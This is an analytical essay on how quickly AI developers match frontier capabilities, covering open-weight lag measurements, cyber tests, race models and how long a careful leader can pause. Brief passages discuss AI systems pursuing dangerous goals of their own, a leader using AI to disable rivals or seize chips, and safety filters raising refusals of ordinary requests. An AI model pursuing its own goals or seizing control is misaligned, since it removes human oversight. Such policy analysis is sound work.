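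DeepMind outlined its AlphaFold 2 method before publishing the full paper and code in July 2021. The same week, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which used ideas from the outline and came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Another academic project, OpenFold, later trained the AlphaFold 2 design from scratch and matched its accuracy.

The pattern was similar with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. DeepMind described it in May 2024 but held back the code until November. A start-up had already released Chai-1 in September, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 about a week after DeepMind's code came out. Both teams reported accuracy roughly comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Academic groups could follow quickly because the main training data, the Protein Data Bank, was public and the models were far cheaper to train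 than frontier language models. DeepMind's original advance seems to have needed unusual insight or effort, since many capable groups were trying and none had matched it, but others didn't need luck to reproduce it once they knew the method.

### Results that nobody has matched

Some results stay unmatched because nobody tries to reproduce them. In 2019 a system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and no other developer appears to have published a system that can do the same. This may only be because few people wanted to spend so much on it after OpenAI had shown it was possible. Even with GPT-3, most developers who could have attempted a replication preferred to build something new, which brings more attention and may sell better.

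Other attempts fall short for reasons that outsiders can't determine. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from 2021, had more weights than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on too little text to get the full benefit of its size. Cottier thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time, run out of money, or met a technical problem they couldn't fix. Only a technical problem would suggest that training such a model takes rare skill or luck.

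OpenAI's mathematical results from September and October 2026 are the most prominent recent claim that still seems unmatched. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis comes closest, but a mathematician worked with the model, while OpenAI's model solved hundreds of problems largely without such help.

No rival matched OpenAI in the 73 days between the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, but that period is too short to show much about how quickly rivals can do so. If they needed six months on average, there would be a 67 percent chance that none had succeeded in that time. If they needed two and a half years, the chance would be 92 percent, which is only about 1.4 times as high.

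It may also be hard to tell whether a rival has matched the result, because its new model may have been trained on the solutions OpenAI has published. A fair comparison would use problems that are still unsolved, and the rival would have to report how many its model failed to solve.

### How famous successes bias the sample

People usually study a frontier result because it became important, and many results, such as GPT-3 and o1, became important because others copied them and built on them. A result that nobody could repeat is easier to forget or to dismiss as an exaggeration.

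Suppose developers announce 20 new capabilities, and rivals reproduce 10 of them within a year. If a historian later hears about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 10, 75 percent of the historian's sample will be successful reproductions, though the true share is 50 percent. The typical time to reproduce a capability will also look too short, because the slowest cases are missing.

Failed attempts to reproduce a result are even harder to find. A company that tries to copy a rival's result and fails has little reason to announce it, whereas DeepSeek gained a great deal of attention by publishing R1. We know that several developers matched o1, but not how many tried, so we can't calculate the success rate.

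Secrecy also hides some successes, which makes reproduction look rarer or slower than it is. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 for a year before announcing it, and other developers may have matched rivals without ever saying so. This bias probably doesn't cancel the others, since companies usually gain more from announcing a success than a failure.

The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI led in both language model cases, and the followers drew on the same papers, chips and people. Six teams copying one method show that it is reliable, but they provide only one example of how hard it was to find.

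The protein contest and the UK network test are less vulnerable to this selection, because the organisers set the task before they knew who would succeed. Researchers could apply the same idea to a better sample by listing every model that set a record on a fixed group of tests in a given year, then counting how many of those records nobody matched within two years.

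## How far followers are behind, as measured

Famous cases are a biased sample, but several groups now run the leading models through the same tests and calculate how far behind the followers are. They pick a score, find the dates on which the leader and the follower first reached it, and subtract. Most of them compare the best open-weight models with the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private.

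Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many tests into one score. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model with at least that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days, or five months.

Measuring the lag at a slightly lower score gives a very different answer. GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and the first open-weight model to reach that score was also K2.6, 256 days later, a lag of more than eight months. The lag changes this much because the best closed score rises in steps; it stayed at 150.0 for three months, then rose to 153.5 in a day. If a company had released a closed model scoring 152 in September, K2.6 would have been seven months behind instead of five. K2.6 didn't catch up with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored nearly two points higher.

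### The main measurements

The scores are also uncertain by several points in either direction. Epoch AI allows for this by recalculating them many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open one scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the best closed model was last level with it or behind it. The average gap was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months for the period since January 2023.

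The four-month average is generous to open-weight models, because a model can count as level even when it is probably worse. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score raises the average to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, keeps a tracker of open-weight models released since May 2024. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, describes his method. He uses one fixed version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the company often changes the tests in its main index. For each open model, he counts the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's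 weights. Most of the open models were two to six months behind. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

Raschka's figures give the lag on the day a model is released. The lag then keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind by 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth, which is one reason the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

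METR, a research non-profit, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete successfully half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's results up to 1 September 2026 and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy.

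In the same fit, open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. If both trends continued, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with each doubling and disappear in less than a year. An earlier projection of this kind failed. In *Prediction* (2026), the AI company Doubleword extended the trend on one benchmark and projected that the gap would close around 3 December 2026, though it warned against relying on a single test. On that date, Raschka's tracker, which uses a different index, still showed a three-month gap.

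The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

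The difference may mean that followers are weaker at long autonomous work than at isolated problems. AISI treats the comparison on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. AISI also probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

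| Measured by | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Raschka | General | May 2024 to December 2026 | mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | data to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
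| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

### Closed rivals and Chinese developers

Epoch AI's scores can also show how far the leading closed developers are behind one another. For each of three record scores, the table gives the number of days until each rival released a model that matched it.

| Record | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, 150.0 (7 August 2025) | set the record | 103 days | 182 days |
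| Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 (18 November 2025) | 23 days | set the record | 79 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 (11 December 2025) | set the record | 70 days | 56 days |

Anthropic's measured lag of 182 days would have been 109 days if Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.11 points higher, so a small change in score can greatly change an individual figure. But the lead did pass from one developer to another, and OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI may have moved its release up in response to Google, but it could do that only because the model was nearly ready.

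The lag between open and closed models is largely a lag between Chinese and American companies. The best open-weight models in Epoch AI's data for the past year are Chinese, and keeping a model closed didn't put a Chinese company further ahead. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in September 2025, slightly less than an open-weight Qwen3 model from July. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8 in August. Measured the same way as K2.6, the Chinese models that set national records between July 2025 and April 2026 were three to eight months behind American models.

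After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, people revised their estimates of the gap. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert thought it had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated four months or more, with six as his best guess. He noted that K3 was much larger than earlier open-weight models, and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models.

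These lags are shorter than the gap in compute would predict. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, with about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI very roughly estimates for GPT-5. By the waiting-time formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait ten months even if the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold a year. Either Moonshot had help that the formula leaves out, such as distillation, or the test scores overstate K2.5's ability.

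### Reasons to think the true lag is longer

There is good evidence that public test scores make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The trends were similar, but the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. If the same ratio applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the true gap would be nearer eight. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can make a model perform worse than it should.

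K3 did much better on tests chosen by its developer, Moonshot, than on one run by the British and American government institutes. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The institutes then tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, and K3 was far behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

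Release dates distort these lags too, as they did for GPT-3 and Gopher. If the leader keeps a finished model for four months before release and the follower for one, a measured lag of four months corresponds to a real lag of seven. When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September, no tracker could include the model behind it. The index also leaves out models with too few public test results, so Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap.

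Distillation makes followers depend on leaders, so the measured lag partly reflects how quickly companies can copy a product once it goes on sale. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) treats K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation, though Moonshot may instead have trained it less on those subjects.

The general figures are all averages, which is their most important limitation for judging a single surprising capability. Suppose a follower matches the leader after four months on each of 39 tests but takes three years on the fortieth. The average lag is 4.8 months, and a reader could not tell from it that one ability was hard to reproduce.

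Trackers that start from a follower's model and look back also miss any ability that no follower has reached. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's index. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* (2025) used a different kind of task and found that, 11 months after o1-preview, neither R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with o1.

The lag varies by ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, because public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers (Interconnects).

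### Downloading a model and running it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at about four and a half bits each, so the file is 1.56 terabytes. It would fit on an ordinary external drive, but Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla suggests running the model on at least 64 AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommend a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines of that size for a busy service.

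Smaller open-weight models are noticeably weaker. Mozilla scored the best one that fits on a single server at 52.6 and the best that fits on a single chip at 40, which are 10 and 23 points below the top score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the first closed model to reach 51 on the Artificial Analysis index was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March. If Mozilla's scores are comparable to that index, someone with one server on 1 September was at most six months behind the closed frontier. Someone with one chip was probably much further behind.

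People can also run very large models on small machines. Willison describes someone running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. For each token, the software reads the parts of the model it needs from the disk, which is much slower than keeping the whole model in memory. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. A machine that produced ten tokens a second would need almost four months to generate that many.

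Renting is far easier than buying the hardware. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, an attempt of that length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who rents the chips and installs the model privately also avoids most supervision. So the hardware requirement keeps hobbyists from running the best open-weight models, but it does little to stop a company or a well-funded criminal group.

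### What a steady lag implies about luck

If a follower needed one lucky find to catch up each time, lags would vary widely. With the constant success rate assumed earlier and an average lag of four months, 39 percent of lags would be under two months and 22 percent would be over six, including 5 percent over a year. Only 38 percent would fall between two and six months. Raschka found most lags in that range, which fits followers who make many small improvements, since their good and bad luck largely cancels out.

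Some of that regularity comes from how people measure it. Combining many tests into one score smooths out differences between abilities, and trackers focus on leading open-weight models, so a company that tried for two years and failed doesn't appear. Even so, several companies have repeatedly reached the leaders' general level within months. That would be hard to explain if a good recipe usually failed when someone else tried it, so luck in training can't be a major obstacle to matching the leaders' general ability.

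The lag of open-weight models is weak evidence about luck in discovery, because their developers may have learned the leader's methods instead of finding their own. The gaps of a few weeks between OpenAI and Google are better evidence, because neither company had much time to learn from the other's release. But the two companies may have shared ideas before then, and the gaps are between their overall scores, so either could still have found a particular ability by luck.

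AISI warned that the earlier lag of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 in October corresponds to the closed frontier of March or April, which is too close to the jump to show whether GLM-5.3 had matched it. An open-weight model that completed AISI's 32-step attack would be much clearer evidence.

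## Whether a cautious developer can match a reckless one

If rivals usually match the leaders' general ability within months, a careful developer should be able to catch up with a reckless one. That is reassuring only if five claims are all true:

1. Other developers can reproduce the capability.
2. The careful developers have at least as many resources as the reckless one.
3. They learn in time that the capability exists.
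4. They can reproduce it before it does serious harm.
5. Having it helps them to prevent or limit that harm.

If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 59 percent chance that all five are true. At 80 percent each, the chance is 33 percent. Disaster could still be avoided if a claim is false, since the reckless developer may do no harm or other defences may work.

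A cautious developer's chances of matching the first one also depend on whether the first is merely reckless or means to do harm. A reckless company usually wants customers, so it advertises what its system can do and sells access. Rivals then hear about the capability and can train on the system's outputs. A malicious group would try to hide the capability.

### How the reason for the first success changes the answer

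| Why the first success is hard to repeat | Can careful developers reproduce it? | How much do resources help? | What could make them too late? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luck in discovery | Yes, by searching or by learning the method | A lot, if they know where to search | Searching in the wrong places |
| Luck in training | Yes, by repeating the run | A lot | Runs that take months |
| A secret insight | Only if someone else has the idea or finds another route | Little | Nothing reliably speeds up the search |
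| Scarce resources | Yes, if they can get the same resources | They decide the outcome | Time to obtain chips, data or staff |

A lucky find by a small group favours large laboratories. A laboratory that runs 5,000 experiments a year needs about ten weeks on average to find a one-in-1,000 change if it knows what kind of change to look for. If it had to spread its experiments evenly over 20 kinds, it would need four years on average. A hint that ruled out 19 of them would speed up the search as much as 20 times the computing power.

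Reproducing a lucky training run mostly takes money. If one run in five succeeds and each costs $100 million, a developer that knows the recipe can get a 90 percent chance of at least one success by spending about $1.1 billion.

A capability is hard to match when it depends on a secret insight, because even a large budget may not produce the idea. A malicious group that stays small and sells nothing can make it hard for others to hire someone who knows the idea or to infer it from the system's outputs. Even capable rivals came close to matching AlphaFold 2 only after DeepMind outlined its method.

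A small reckless group is unlikely to lead in general ability because computing power is scarce. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, because most of these need a very capable model. They note an exception for specialised scientific models. An early version of AlphaFold, for example, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. Large developers have the advantage in chips, but they aren't always careful. If the reckless developer is one of the largest companies, or a government, careful ones may have fewer resources.

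Careful developers may also learn of a capability too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape testing, so the leader may not know what its own model can do. A company can also use a powerful system internally without releasing it. An article in Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks might come from such internal use, which rules about releases don't address.

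### The safety delay

A careful follower's total delay is the time it takes to catch up plus the time it spends on safety. Suppose it reaches the capability four months after the reckless developer and, after finishing its tests, needs another three months to put defences in place, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. The table counts months from the reckless developer's success.

| | One-month safety delay | Six-month safety delay |
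| --- | --- | --- |
| The careful developer reaches the capability | 4 | 4 |
| It starts to use the capability | 5 | 10 |
| Its defences are in place | 8 | 13 |

If the reckless developer's system first does serious harm after nine months, the defences are ready a month early in one case and four months late in the other. If the careful developer starts work only when it hears of the capability, and the reckless one hides it for three months, every figure rises by three months and the defences are too late in both cases. A developer can shorten the delay by preparing tests and safeguards before it has the capability, but only for dangers it has foreseen.

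Safety work can delay a release by several months. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company had strong enough safeguards, and predicts that many companies would soon have similar models. By 22 May Anthropic still had not released the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated network attack, so a rival caught up on that test while Anthropic was still working on safeguards.

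However, delaying public release need not delay defensive work. Microsoft, Cisco and other selected companies were already using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software.

There is less evidence that safeguards make a model much weaker. In 2022 OpenAI trained models to follow instructions using human ratings of their answers. People preferred answers from one with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. The training lowered scores on some tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in pretraining text. However, Anthropic reported in 2025 that one set of filters on its model's inputs and outputs increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

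Safeguards against hacking are more of a hindrance to defenders, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams its models with fewer safeguards, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The programme restores much of the capability that the safeguards remove, but only for approved teams.

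### When matching is not enough

A malicious group needs only a model good enough for the harm it has in mind, not the best in the world. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly, so many groups could reach it even if careful developers stayed well ahead of everyone else.

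Toner calls the time between a frontier model first having an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. If a malicious developer gets the ability first, there may be no buffer.

Even if a cautious developer catches up, the reckless developer's system remains in use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which a follower that doesn't pace its work for safety could still cause a catastrophe on its own, however careful the leader is. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a more extreme possibility, in which very many people can build dangerous general AI before anyone can build a safe version. Or someone might build a safe system first that can't protect against the unsafe ones that follow.

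In biology, defenders may gain little from having the same capability as an attacker. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. Toner suggests measures that don't depend on matching the attacker's AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend more work of this general kind, because controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

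### What happened when defenders went first

Defenders can reduce the danger a lot without finding every flaw, even though an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. If nobody fixes any, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If defenders fix 95, the chance falls to 41 percent, and if they fix 99, to 10 percent.

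Defenders usually have more computing power than criminals, so they can run more copies of a model. Developers can give defenders access first, and software makers can prepare a fix before they announce a flaw. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers if defenders could find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploited them.

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, is the best test of this so far. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations that had access with Chinese technology firms that didn't. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month each, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who specialised in these organisations' software moved on to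 other companies' code, which may have helped companies without access.

Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the organisations' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Disclosures rose to 2.2 times their earlier number, which by itself would lower the share by 55 percent. So the study provides good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't cause a wave of attacks, but little evidence yet that early access reduced attacks. Early access may have removed flaws that attackers would have found later. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

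Results are much worse for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws listed in Anthropic's public record of its findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The volunteers have to check each report and write the fix. Curl's maintainers, who look after a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

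The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But Mythos was clearly better at exploiting them on a US government test that Mosk cites, scoring 57.2 against 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

A fix protects only the people who install it. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a study that found companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

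In August 2026 researchers using OpenAI's models found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. PHP's maintainers had two months to prepare a fix before the public announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, Amazon still saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement, and attackers broke into systems in several countries within days after it. But the damage seems to have been limited, as Hacktron's *php2shell* found no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks.

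Hacktron, a security company, suggests that one reason was that the attack was hard to adapt to each website. In an isolated test, it gave five models a working version and asked them to adapt it to another site. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. Three open-weight models failed, including one that tried for more than 20 hours. This was a single task, but it suggests that attackers may need more ability than the best open-weight models had in October, even when they start with a working attack.

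In both the Glasswing and PHP cases, defenders had the strongest models first. If a malicious group had found the PHP flaws with a better model, the maintainers wouldn't have had two months to prepare.

### Why rivals may cut safety

Even developers that value safety may become reckless if they fear losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When μ is large, ability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

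Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the extra risk of disaster costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the most able team always wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent when e is 1 and 20 percent when e is 0.5.

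The table applies their formulas with μ at 2.

| | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows every ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in all four cases. Adding teams generally does too, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters enough. The teams that cut safety are then the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

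Frontier companies can see how rivals' released models score, so they are probably closer to the last column than to the first. If so, the model implies that easy reproduction has a drawback, because whatever helps a careful developer catch up also shrinks the leader's margin and gives the leader a reason to spend less on safety.

The model has two limitations here. All its teams have the same preferences, so none is careful on principle or reckless by temperament. The race also ends when one team builds the first AI, so a team that comes second can't limit the damage.

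### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, distinguishes between cautious and incautious developers. He worries mainly about AI systems that pursue dangerous goals of their own. A cautious developer that deploys such a system too soon could cause a catastrophe, but if it waits too long, someone less cautious may cause one instead. He calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield where one mine can endanger all the runners.

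He hopes that cautious developers will together have enough power to contain the others at any time. They could use safe AI systems to fix security flaws, study how to make the next systems safe, and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. They could share safety methods widely while guarding their weights, and merge or make agreements so they don't have to race each other. Demonstrating the danger might also persuade an incautious developer to become cautious. If none of this worked, he thinks governments might have to stop dangerous projects by force.

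Karnofsky thinks that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it safe enough to rule out catastrophe. If so, the delays for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are weak evidence of how long a cautious developer would need with a much more powerful system. Even if safety added only about 10 percent to the effort, he would be worried, because so many developers might skip it.

In principle, a developer should deploy when waiting is riskier than deploying. Suppose that cutting its safety delay from six months to one raises the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe from 2 to 8 percent. The shorter delay is worthwhile only if deploying five months earlier lowers the chance of a catastrophe from someone else's system by more than six percentage points. Nobody can measure these numbers well, and Karnofsky warns that developers will tend to believe their own systems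 are safer.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams so that they feel less need to race. This helps only if the developers would rather go slowly. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, a careful developer can't count on a reckless one slowing down when the pressure eases.

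### Whether an early lead could become permanent

A careful developer can't catch up if the leader shuts it out. Pilz and colleagues describe commercial ways this could happen. The leader might build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, use its early profits to cut costs, or try to exclude smaller competitors. In fields such as financial trading, where success depends on beating an opponent, even a slightly better model could bring most of the rewards.

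People who expect a permanent lead usually worry more that AI systems will speed up AI research. A follower could then stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew. Suppose a leader's first doubling in ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 23 months and a week, its ability has doubled five times. The ability of a follower four months behind on the same path has doubled twice and is partway through a third doubling, so the leader is about six times as able. Growth like this can't continue, since the model implies infinite ability after 24 months. But the leader might need only a brief advantage of that size to disable its rivals' systems or take control of the chips they depend on.

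A cautious developer may still be able to match a reckless one. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI has effects only once people turn new methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader's progress diffuses to the follower, so a faster leader also speeds up the follower to some extent. The lead in general ability has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times, and none has shut the others out.

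Commercial dominance also would not necessarily stop a rival, because a company with funding from a government or another outside source can keep training models without many customers. To stop it, the leader would have to deny it chips, sabotage its systems or persuade a government to ban it. A reckless leader may be more willing to take these steps than a careful one. The record so far comes from years when people still did most AI research, so it is weak evidence about what a leader could do once its systems had taken over that work.

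## How long a careful leader can hold back

A careful developer that is ahead has to judge how long it can pause to work on safety before a less careful rival passes it. A rival that is six months behind will need more than six months to catch up if it has been relying on the leader's work.

### Why a follower slows down when the leader stops

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan describes a follower that makes some progress each month through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. While the leader keeps advancing, the gap stays open and the follower keeps learning. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to learn, until it advances only through its own research.

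In the simplest version, the follower's own research goes at a constant speed. Let δ be the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and let u be the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader, so u is 4. At its starting speed, it would close the gap in six months. But after six months 31 percent of the gap remains, and the follower is moving at less than half its starting speed. It draws level after about 12 months.

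| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time with a six-month lag |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

Nobody has measured this share. Gan took the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, and worked out how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both to be true. In the full version of the model, where computing power grows and AI speeds up research, the answer is 81 percent. The model therefore shows how heavily the follower would have to depend on a leader six months ahead for that leader to stop safely for a year, but it doesn't show that the leader can safely do so.

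The follower in this calibration is also very weak, doing its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute. Moonshot had roughly a tenth of the leader's compute when it trained Kimi K2.5, and a follower with that share would do its own research at 32 percent of the leader's speed. Gan gives catch-up times of 9.1 months for a follower at 27 percent of the leader's speed and 7.6 months for one at 42 percent, so a company like Moonshot might need eight or nine months instead of 12.

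A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would need only 4.4 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, because it would have more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closer to this case. If one of them stopped, its American rivals would probably pass it long before a Chinese company did.

### What the leader gains by waiting

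The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe along the way. Both figures are AI Futures Project's judgements. The table adds a follower that races throughout.

| What the leader does | Chance of a catastrophe from either developer |
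| --- | --- |
| Races, with half its compute on making AI more capable | 80% |
| Stops for 12 months and uses the spare compute to serve customers | 71% |
| Stops for 12 months and uses the spare compute for safety research | 29% |
| Cuts capability research to 2.5% of its compute | 57% |
| Cuts capability research to 0.85% of its compute | 72% |

These percentages are useful for comparison, but they are not forecasts. A pause does little good by itself, and most of the benefit comes from the safety research the leader does in the meantime. Going slower can make things worse. At 0.85 percent, the leader only just stays ahead and takes almost four years to finish. During that time the follower runs dangerous systems of its own, which account for 59 of the 72 percentage points.

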